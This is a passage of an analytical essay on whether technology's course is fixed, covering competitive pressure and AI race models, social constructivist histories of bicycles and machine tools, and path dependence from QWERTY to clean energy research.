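A few striking cases can't show how strong competitive pressure usually is. The best attempt to measure it is Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which follows twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

Milner and Solstad start by observing that new technologies nearly always have powerful domestic opponents. Canal owners threatened by railways, for example, lobby the government to keep railways out. A government will often give in if it feels safe from other countries, but fear of a foreign rival gives it a reason to overrule the lobby. Milner and Solstad argue that governments have more to fear when power is spread evenly among countries, because challenges are then more likely.

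To measure how evenly power is spread, they use each country's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. They combine the shares into one number, which is higher when a few countries hold most of the resources. They then test whether countries adopted new technologies faster in years when power was spread more evenly, comparing each technology in each country over time. The main test uses about 82,500 observations.

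Countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated. The use of a technology per person grew by about 4.3 per cent a year when concentration was at its average level, and by 5.6 per cent when it was one standard deviation lower, which is a fairly ordinary change. That difference shortens the time it takes for use to double from about sixteen years to about twelve and a half. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but the reverse was not true. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger.

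Sweden shows how this can work. Its parliament had rejected public money for railways for more than 25 years, and private attempts had failed. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament agreed to large public investments in railways, which supporters compared to building fortifications. People already knew that railways were useful to the military, but they had become more worried. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending nearly 15 per cent of government revenue on building railways.

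This is good evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but it is weaker than one might expect from 82,500 observations. All countries share one international system, and its concentration changes slowly, so the data contain only a few independent rises and falls. Other things that changed over the same decades could explain part of the result. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that cause and effect are hard to separate, partly because steel and energy are products of technology, but the result holds when they leave those two out.

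Even taken at face value, the estimated effect is moderate. A more competitive world shortened the doubling time by about four years. This affected when countries adopted a technology, and lobbies and governments evidently had a large effect too. The study also covers technologies that already existed. Milner and Solstad found no link between the concentration of power and how quickly people invented the twenty technologies, so their results support adaptationism about the spread of AI better than about the decision to build a new kind of AI.

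### A model of a race

Competition can also affect how carefully people build a technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect in a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In their model there are $n$ teams. Each has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is $c - s$, so adding safety reduces its speed by the same amount, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly determines who wins when $\mu$ is large, but when $\mu$ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

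Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning in place of a rival is worth $se$. Against this, the team had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

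$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

With $\mu = 1$ and enmity $e = 1$, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster with five teams falls to 60 per cent.

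Knowing more about one another makes the teams less safe. The table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When enmity and $\mu$ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

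If the number of teams, their enmity and the value of skill are fixed, a team that chooses to be careful only lets another team win, which is a small-scale example of adaptationism. But people can change the number of teams and their enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams merge, work on joint projects and build trust. They are more cautious about secrecy, because hiding capabilities might reduce the temptation to cut corners but would also make it harder for teams to trust one another.

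The model also leaves out the important possibility that a team could wait, or agree with the others to wait, instead of racing.

### When racing stops paying

A game with two labs can include that possibility. Each lab can race, or it can pace itself, developing AI only as fast as its safety work allows. If both pace, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Now suppose racing is dangerous for everyone, so both labs lose an extra $L$ whenever at least one races. One lab's payoffs are then as follows.

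| What happens | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This lab races alone | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| This lab paces while the other races | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both labs race | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

At $L = 0.5$, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other lab paces, a lab gets 3.5 by racing instead of 3, and if the other lab races, it gets 1.5 instead of 0.5. Both therefore race and get 1.5 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people usually mean this when they call AI an arms race.

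At $L = 2$, a lab whose rival paces gets 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing, so mutual pacing has become an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still one, because a lab that slows down alone goes from 0 to −1. The labs could end up in either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

If a lab thinks its rival will pace with probability $p$, pacing is the better choice when $p$ is greater than $1/L$. At $L = 2$, the lab has to think its rival is more likely than not to pace. At $L = 10$, a chance of a little over one in ten is enough. When $L$ is below 1, a lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace.

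Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, made this kind of argument against the assumption that AI must be an arms race. In her version of an ordinary arms race, building uses up 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players have. At a 50 per cent chance, each player wants to do whatever the other does. With her payoffs, a player always does better by building if the chance is below 45 per cent, and always does better by not building if it is above 90 per cent, even when the other player builds. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. She argues that whether AI is an arms race depends on such numbers, so the existence of rivals is not enough to settle the question.

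She also tried a more detailed model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, an unsafe AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival is putting everything into speed, and half the benefit of one side's safety work carries over to the other. Even then, the better choice in the model is to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe one. This result depends heavily on the rival using the safety work, and Grace accepts that it might not.

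The more serious difficulty is that labs act on what they believe $L$ to be. Two labs that both think the danger is large can pace, but if one of them thinks it is small, that lab will race and both will suffer the loss. Disagreement about the danger is therefore an obstacle to restraint, even among people who would all hold back if they were convinced the danger was large. If a disaster would fall mostly on the public, a company's own $L$ could also be below 1 even when society's is enormous. A government could change the company's choice by making it liable.

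Guns and railways had no large $L$. A country that adopted them became stronger and ran little risk of destroying itself, so the historical cases are evidence mostly about the first two columns of the table. In Dafoe's scheme, the environmental level, which sits above military competition, covers technologies that ruin the societies that win with them. But selection at that level ordinarily works by some societies failing while others survive. If one lab's failure could destroy everyone, selection can help only if people foresee the danger and rule out dangerous options before anyone tries them.

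### How much room competition leaves

The strength of competition varies. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and does not design its cities around the threat of a French invasion. Dafoe replied that warnings about falling behind an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics. He is right, certainly about AI, but such warnings can be influential without being correct, so their influence is a poor measure of the actual threat.

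The pressure also depends on how large an advantage a technology brings and how soon. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) compare AI to electricity, which changed armies through many separate uses, from communications to weapons control, and through the factories that supplied them. They write that these changes took many decades to spread, and that armies gained most where the civilian economy had plenty of electrical engineers and industry. If AI follows the same course, a country loses little by reaching a new model a year after its rival, provided its economy is good at putting AI to use. If AI quickly speeds up AI research itself, a year could matter much more. People who argue for racing usually assume this faster course, which the comparison with electricity doesn't support.

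Finally, groups differ in how long they can hold out. Japan could fall far behind because it was an island and therefore hard to invade. On the open plains of Asia, it would probably have had to keep up or lose its independence much sooner. *Water Above the Ocean* cites the Amish as a present-day example of people who keep to older methods despite the economic incentives to change. They live in a country that protects their property and defends them from invasion, so they can be less productive than their neighbours without losing their land by force. A country that slowed its AI development would have no such protector. It would have to rely on a lead over its rivals, like the one or two years that Dario Amodei hoped export controls would provide, or on an agreement that its rivals would slow down too.

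## The view that social choices shape what gets built

Competition may push countries to adopt useful technologies, but it often doesn't determine what form those technologies take. Social constructivists study how people settle on that form by examining the years when designers and users were still arguing about a technology. They usually find that the technology could have turned out differently.

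The approach's best-known method comes from *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, by the sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984). They first identify the relevant social groups, meaning people or organisations who see a technology in the same way. Users and makers usually count, and so do opponents. Pinch and Bijker then list the problems each group has with the technology and the proposed solutions. Different groups can understand the same object differently, and engineers can design it in more than one workable way, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. This flexibility ends with closure, when the groups come to regard their problems as solved and one design becomes standard.

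### The bicycle

Their main example is the penny-farthing, or high-wheeler, of the 1870s and 1880s. Its pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. At 60 turns a minute, a 40-inch wheel goes about 7 miles an hour and a 56-inch wheel about 10.

Young men "of means and nerve" rode high-wheelers for sport, and makers gave the machines larger and larger front wheels. Women and older men saw them as dangerous, because the rider sat almost directly above the centre of the front wheel and usually went over the handlebars if it hit a brick. Convention also kept women off bicycles. In 1885 a magazine told a young woman that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Some people disliked bicycles and threw stones at the riders.

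Bicycle makers responded to safety worries by lowering the front wheel, moving the saddle back or putting the small wheel in front. In 1879 Lawson's Bicyclette had a fairly low front wheel and a chain to the back one. It looks like the ancestor of the modern bicycle, but it failed commercially, while some modified high-wheelers that now seem like dead ends went on sale. Pinch and Bijker conclude that the path from the penny-farthing to the modern bicycle looks straight only in hindsight. They date the invention of the "safety bicycle" to the whole period from 1879 to 1898. By 1898, people took for granted that a bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres.

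The air tyre had few friends at first.

| Group | What they cared about | First opinion of the air tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Dunlop and other promoters | Vibration on small wheels | It solved the problem |
| Sporting cyclists | Speed | They had no use for it, as vibration didn't bother them |
| Most engineers | Skidding and keeping the tyre inflated | It would make bicycles less safe |
| General public | Appearance | It looked ridiculous |

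Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed until it beat all its rivals. In 1890 R. J. Mecredy won every British championship for safety bicycles on air tyres, and soon no serious racer used anything else. The sporting cyclists had never agreed that vibration was a problem, but they accepted the tyre because it solved a different one, how to go as fast as possible. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. They do not explain how the engineers came to accept the tyre. This is an important gap because the engineers had the most technical objections.

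Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that the method largely leaves out differences in power. In *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, Rosen makes the related criticism that Pinch and Bijker separate the development of a design from the society around it. Only some groups can pay for the design they want, which matters a great deal in the history of machine tools.

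### Machine tools

The historian David Noble argues in *Social choice in machine design* (1979) that a technology can take a range of forms, and that people with power choose among them. He compares two ways of automating machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists traditionally controlled these tools by hand, and engineers developed both methods of automation after the Second World War.

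General Electric and a few smaller firms developed record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the machine then made copies by replaying the tape. Numerical control replaced the machinist's demonstration with calculation. Programmers turned an engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part, then into a path for the cutting tool, and finally into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on a tape.

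Numerical control won, and Noble thinks managers liked it partly because it took skill, and control over it, away from the shop floor. Earl Lundgren, a sociologist who surveyed workshops in the late 1960s, did find that planning had moved from the shop floor to the office.

Low cost doesn't explain the choice of numerical control, at least in the early years. The American military spent at least $62 million on it between 1949 and 1959. By 1953 only one company had invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to buy more than 100 of the machines for its contractors and to pay for installation, maintenance and training. Manufacturers then competed to meet the Air Force's specifications and had no reason to make anything cheaper.

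The same happened with software. The Air Force favoured a programming language called APT, which could guide a tool along five axes but needed bigger computers and more skilled programmers. Many aircraft plants already had simpler languages that worked, but their senior managers made them switch to APT because they wanted Air Force contracts that covered costs and added a profit.

But much of this would have happened even if no manager had cared about controlling workers. The Air Force wanted wings and engine blades in shapes that were very difficult to cut, and record-playback could only repeat what a machinist had already cut. Britain offers a rough comparison. Hamilton's (1997) thesis on industrial control describes four British projects to build automatic controllers for machine tools in the mid-1950s. The expected market never appeared, and the firms abandoned all the early projects.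 British managers presumably wanted control over their workers too, so that wish was probably not enough to sell the machines. *The politics of programming*, a post on the blog Rough Type, adds that postwar excitement about digital computers helped numerical control.

Military money is therefore the best-supported explanation for why numerical control prevailed over record-playback. Managers' desire for control plausibly contributed too, and may explain why so few firms returned to record-playback for simpler work. Either way, the reason was not that numerical control was the cheapest way to make ordinary parts.

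Its effects on workers are a separate matter. After Noble expanded the study into a book, Kuttner and Fallows debated it in *The New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, who headed a toolmaking company, wrote that the aerospace industry had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. Most were in small workshops, where he thought they gave workers more skilled jobs. Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably makes work less skilled. Some of this is consistent with Noble's theory, which held that a machine's effects depend on the relative strength of workers and managers and often differ from what its designers expected.

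### Whether objects can be political

Political theorist Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (*Daedalus*, 1980) makes two claims that people often confuse. Winner used "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people.

His first claim is that a design can settle a dispute in somebody's favour. In the 1880s the owner of the McCormick reaper works in Chicago was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders. He spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines produced worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after three years, but by then the union was gone. A design can also favour some people without anyone intending it. Steps in front of public buildings kept disabled people out, though most of the architects weren't trying to do that.

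The second claim is that some technologies come with a particular political arrangement. Winner distinguished a strong version, in which the technology cannot work without the arrangement, from a weaker one, in which the two fit well together. The atom bomb was his clearest example of the strong version. Any country that has one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a strict chain of command to control it. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim when they said it suited local, democratic control.

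Many cases are harder to classify. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways required large hierarchies of managers, because small family firms could not run trains safely and regularly over long distances. Winner accepted that large systems are highly compatible with central control, but left open whether they require it. He mentioned worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible evidence that they do not.

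This second claim is determinist about a technology's consequences, but not about whether people adopt it. A society that dislikes a technology's politics can refuse it, unless competition makes refusal too damaging. Winner also thought people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix its design. This is close to Hughes's idea of momentum.

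### The low bridges

Winner's most famous example of a political design is also his most doubtful. Robert Moses oversaw the building of roads and parks around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Many of the 200 or so bridges over his Long Island parkways are unusually low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner wrote that Moses kept them low to block buses, which were twelve feet tall, so that poor and black New Yorkers, who usually relied on public transport, would have trouble reaching the park at Jones Beach.

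He took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. *Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) traces it to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep buses out. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing how low the bridges were and measuring one with his arm. Of the two, only Shapiro had direct knowledge of the order.

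Joerges calls the story counterfactual. Buses could reach the beaches by many other roads, and the law already barred them from the parkways, so Moses didn't need low bridges to exclude them. According to the Canadian Centre for Architecture's *Talking About Devious Design*, historians of American planning reject the story. Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* is more cautious and calls the truth complex.

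Moses may well have wanted to keep poor people away. Shapiro's account is some evidence of that, and Caro reports that Moses also vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach. The evidence that the bridges kept people away is much weaker, because buses had other routes. Winner's general claim doesn't depend on the bridges, since the McCormick machines also support it. Joerges found 151 journal citations of Winner's essay by 1998, and some retellings had added unsupported details, such as the claim that the parkways were the only way to the beach.

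### The determinist reply

A determinist can accept nearly all these findings. Studies of design can explain why numerical control beat record-playback, or why one kind of bicycle took longer to succeed than another. They explain much less about why bicycles and automated machine tools spread across the industrial world. Dafoe thinks close-up studies miss large patterns of this kind.

The bicycle fits this reply fairly well. A chain drive can make a 28-inch wheel turn twice for each turn of the pedals, which carries the rider as far as a 56-inch wheel on a high-wheeler, so riders no longer had to choose between speed and safety. Once the safety bicycle had air tyres, it was faster and safer than the high-wheeler and shook its rider less, so nearly every group had a reason to prefer it. Herlihy, in *Bicycle*, holds that high-wheel production laid the technical and social foundation for the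 safety bicycle, which makes even the order in which the two designs appeared look less accidental. Racing probably made people accept air tyres sooner, but it is hard to believe that cyclists would have ignored them for long without it.

Machine tools are a harder case for the determinist. If Kuttner is right, many small workshops eventually chose numerical control without the Air Force telling them to. But by then the military had spent heavily on improving it, while record-playback had received no comparable support. Numerical control's later success therefore doesn't show that it would have won if both had received equal funding.

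### What efficiency means

Determinists often say that the more efficient technology wins in the end. Constructivists reply that efficiency depends on someone's purposes. Efficiency compares what people get out of a process with what they put in, and somebody has to decide what to count. Pinch and Bijker point out that speed on a racetrack was only one possible test of a bicycle, and that a bicycle that was fast on the track might not perform as well on ordinary roads.

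The mechanical tomato harvester is another of Winner's examples. Researchers at the University of California began developing it in the late 1940s, and it cut the cost of harvesting by about $5 to $7 a ton. Plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine. Harvesters cost more than $50,000 each, which suited large farms. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. A large grower could call the harvester efficient because it lowered the cost per ton, but a farmworker could accept that figure and still disagree because it leaves out the lost jobs.

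Which machine is better can depend on the buyer's purposes, but it doesn't always. Suppose machine A scores 8 for precision and 3 for cheapness, while machine B scores 5 and 7. A buyer who gives precision 80 per cent of the weight prefers A, by 7.0 to 5.4. A buyer who weights the two equally prefers B, by 6.0 to 5.5. But if B scored 9 and 7, it would be better for both buyers, and for anyone else who cared only about precision and cheapness.

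The safety bicycle with air tyres was better for almost everyone, but numerical control in the 1950s was not. The Air Force wanted complex shapes and could pay for them, while a small workshop needed an affordable way to make the same simple parts repeatedly. The constructivist argument is strongest in cases like this one, where rival designs are good at different things and one group can impose its own standard for choosing between them.

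A determinist might answer that competition forces firms to judge a technology by its costs, because a firm that ignores them will go bankrupt. That is often true in a competitive market, but the Air Force was spending public money, and McCormick could afford three years of expensive castings to break a union. How freely people can choose their own criteria therefore depends on how strong the competition is.

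### Applying the method to AI

Some recent work in science and technology studies, which grew partly out of social constructivism, looks at how different groups interpret AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fears that AI more capable than humans would wipe out humanity, and wants governments to halt or strictly regulate its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to bring abundance and opposes restrictions. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and would refuse harmful systems even if engineers could build them.

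These are much like Pinch and Bijker's social groups, since each sees a different problem in the same technology and wants a different solution. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three outlooks treat AI's course as largely settled. But they also report that DAIR thinks people can reshape or reject AI, which fits poorly with that claim.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises forecasts in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government to AI for including feedback that worsens the loss but leaving out feedback that could slow it, such as organised opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's version of the open-door metaphor, in which people choose twice, first when they invent something and again when they adopt it. His criticism is fair for forecasts in which nobody resists, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed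 against the competitive pressure Dafoe describes.

Both papers support the view that the rules for AI, and decisions to use it in areas such as policing and health care, are still open to political choice. Their evidence comes from manifestos and forecasts, so it can't show whether the technical features of present models were also open to choice. To show that neural networks, or the chat window through which many people use them, were open to choice, a historian would need the kind of evidence Noble had for machine tools, which included a workable alternative and records of why the people with money chose something else.

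## The view that research can be redirected

Record-playback lost its funding before it could catch up with numerical control. Economists argue more generally that when a technology improves with use, whichever version gets ahead first tends to stay ahead, so a small push at the right moment could decide which one people end up using. Anyone who hopes to redirect research relies on something like this argument. They can accept the determinist's claim that useful technologies nearly always arrive, and still think that money and talent can change the order in which they arrive or the form they take.

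### How an early lead can settle the outcome

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) built a simple model of this. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it (increasing returns), because makers learn from experience or users benefit from using the same technology as others.

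Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. At the start, a buyer gets 10 from their favourite and 8 from the other technology, and every new user adds 0.1 to a technology's value. If A has $n_A$ users and B has $n_B$, someone who prefers B will still choose A when

$$8 + 0.1\,n_A > 10 + 0.1\,n_B$$

which happens once A is more than 20 users ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, and B gets no more users. Arthur calls this lock-in. Until then the lead wanders up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game, and either technology could win. On average it takes a little over 400 buyers for one of them to get far enough ahead.

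A head start of ten users would raise A's chance of winning from 50 to about 74 per cent. But once A is 100 users ahead, B would need a subsidy of more than 8 per buyer to win back even the people who prefer it. This is much like Hughes's technological momentum.

The winner can also be the worse technology. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes a second case, in which all buyers have the same tastes but B improves faster than A.

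| Earlier users of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A to the next buyer | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B to the next buyer | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A, which makes A better, so nobody ever tries B. A government could change this by paying the first 20 buyers to choose B, at a total cost of about 63. After that, buyers would choose B without being paid, and the first 100 buyers would together get 390 more from B than from A. If the government waited until A had 50 users, it would have to pay 37 buyers about 207 in total.

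The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that this doesn't require a government. If B is really so good, its owner can sell it at a loss at first and raise the price later. Puffert replies that this works only if someone can foresee how good B will become, and people usually can't when a technology is new. He is right, but a government that wants to back B needs the same foresight.

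### Balls in an urn

Probability theorists have a simpler model of the same process. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red twice is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of drawing blue twice is the same, which leaves one third for one of each. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls.

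Mailler (2023), in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, proves that the same holds after any number of draws. The chance of a particular sequence of $n$ draws depends on how many are red but not on their order. If $j$ are red, it is

$$\frac{j!\,(n-j)!}{(n+1)!}$$

There are $n!/(j!\,(n-j)!)$ sequences with $j$ reds, and multiplying this number by the probability of each sequence gives $1/(n+1)$, whatever $j$ is. As the urn fills, the share of red balls settles at a value between 0 and 100 per cent, with all values equally likely. The early draws matter most. If the urn instead starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share of red falls between about 29 and 71 per cent in 95 cases out of 100.

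This urn rarely ends up nearly all one colour, whereas a single technology often ends up with nearly all of its market. Arthur (1994), in *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, recalls that he needed a more general process, in which a colour's chance of gaining the next ball could depend on its share in any way. If a majority colour's chance is always greater than its share, one colour eventually makes up almost all of the urn.

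Under a different rule, the starting mix of balls makes no difference in the long run. Suppose that drawing red adds two red balls and one blue, while drawing blue adds three red and two blue. The share of blue then approaches 37 per cent, even from a start of a million balls of one colour and a single ball of the other. Determinists in effect think that technology works like this second urn, while Arthur thinks that some technologies work like the first. Neither side can prove its view mathematically, so both argue from cases.

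### The QWERTY keyboard

The favourite example of those who think research can be redirected is the standard English keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the typebars, the metal arms carrying the letters, from jamming. The gunmaker Remington began making the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Some rival machines had no typebars and used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

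Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change a machine's layout cheaply, but typists could not easily learn a new one. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

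David concluded that the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The US Navy tested it during the Second World War and reported that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the reported gain was about 74 per cent.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), they describe a Navy report that they traced to an organisation called Dvorak International. In the report, 14 typists went from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, while 18 others retrained on QWERTY improved by only 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first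 four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. By one account, Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

The studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer give Dvorak's keyboard an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent. Puffert also reports an estimate of about 10 per cent from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics. Puffert accepts that switching would not be worthwhile, but notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's account of how typing lessons helped QWERTY win.

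Kay argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY won on merit. He counted how often typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would make neighbouring typebars strike in succession, which could jam them. With QWERTY this happens about once in 860 words, with Dvorak's layout once in 27, and with an alphabetical one once in 14. David can answer that other machines had solved the jamming problem by then, but Remington was evidently still selling typewriters that could jam.

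QWERTY seems to have been adopted for a good reason that no longer applies, and to slow typing by a few per cent. This is real path dependence, but the harm is small. It is compatible with Dafoe's suspicion that the better technology usually wins, because the alternatives were never much better.

Britain's coal wagons are harder for him to explain. By Puffert's account, the railways kept hauling small, antiquated wagons until the mid-twentieth century, although modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries owned many of the wagons, the rules protected those owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Britain solved the problem only after nationalising both industries. So lock-in can be expensive and last for decades, but a change in the law can still end it.

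### Early electric cars

Arthur also named the steam, electric and petrol engines of the 1890s as competing technologies. In 1900 American factories made 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. Within about two decades petrol cars had almost the whole market. In the simplest version of Arthur's model, the technology that gets ahead wins. Steam and electric cars were ahead in 1900 but lost, so a lucky start can't explain petrol's success.

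Batteries probably explain more. A kilogram of petrol holds roughly 12,000 watt-hours of energy, and a kilogram of lead–acid battery about 30. Even if an engine wastes four-fifths of its fuel, a kilogram of petrol moves a car much further than a kilogram of battery. Electric cars suited short trips in towns with a power supply, but much of America had no electricity. Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen estimated in 2021 that most American carmakers would probably have chosen electric cars if power grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier. That would make the outcome path dependent, but it would have depended on the spread of power grids, which no carmaker could have influenced.

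In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested the moderate view that early electric cars were not practical, but that costly early investment might have brought modern ones forward by five or ten years. The history of batteries fits this view. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and makers of camcorders, phones and laptops paid for much of their improvement before carmakers bought them in large numbers. By 2024, more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids, and earlier funding for car batteries could plausibly have changed when they reached that share.

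### Where researchers choose to work

Arthur studied how buyers choose between existing technologies. The economist Daron Acemoglu asked how researchers choose what to invent. His theory of directed technical change, set out fully in 2002, assumes that researchers pursue the most profitable inventions. An invention earns more if it helps produce expensive goods or if many people will use it.

Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied the theory to energy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, published in 2012. Scientists in their model work on either clean or dirty technology. The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

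$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d}\times\left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\times\frac{L_c}{L_d}\times\frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

where $\eta$ is the chance that research succeeds, $p$ the price of the energy, $L$ the number of workers producing it, $A$ how advanced the technology already is, and $\alpha$ the share of machines in production. If the ratio is above 1, scientists choose clean research.

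The last term favours whichever technology is ahead, since new research builds on old. The price term favours the one behind, because its product is scarcer and dearer. The balance depends on how readily buyers replace one kind of energy with the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$. If research is equally likely to succeed in both fields, the ratio comes to roughly

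$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

If $\alpha = 1/3$, $\varepsilon = 3$ and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, clean research is about 40 per cent as profitable as dirty research, so all the scientists work on dirty technology and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplied the profits of clean research by a little over 2.5 would move them to clean technology. If clean technology then improved by 2 per cent a year while dirty technology did not improve, it would catch up in 35 years. The government could then end the subsidy and the scientists would keep working on clean technology. If clean technology started out only a quarter as advanced, catching up would take 70 years.

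Temporary support can therefore redirect research permanently, but only if clean and dirty energy are close substitutes, meaning that they do much the same job at a similar cost. If they are weak substitutes, scientists still switch to clean research, but a growing economy also keeps using more dirty energy, and temporary support isn't enough to prevent an environmental disaster. The model also assumes that clean research is about as productive as dirty research with the same number of scientists. A determinist can deny this in any particular case, because one path might be inherently harder.

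Some evidence suggests that researchers behave as the theory predicts. Aghion and colleagues found in 2016 that carmakers facing higher fuel prices took out more patents on electric and hybrid cars and fewer on combustion engines. Firms that had already worked on clean cars were also more likely to continue.

### Solar power

Solar power is the best test of whether governments can redirect research on a large scale. Drago calls energy one of the most profound examples of people changing which technologies come first. He argues that governments and investors supported renewable energy until it became competitive. He overstates the result when he writes that renewables provide close to half of all electricity. In 2024, they made up nearly half of the world's generating capacity but produced about a third of its electricity.

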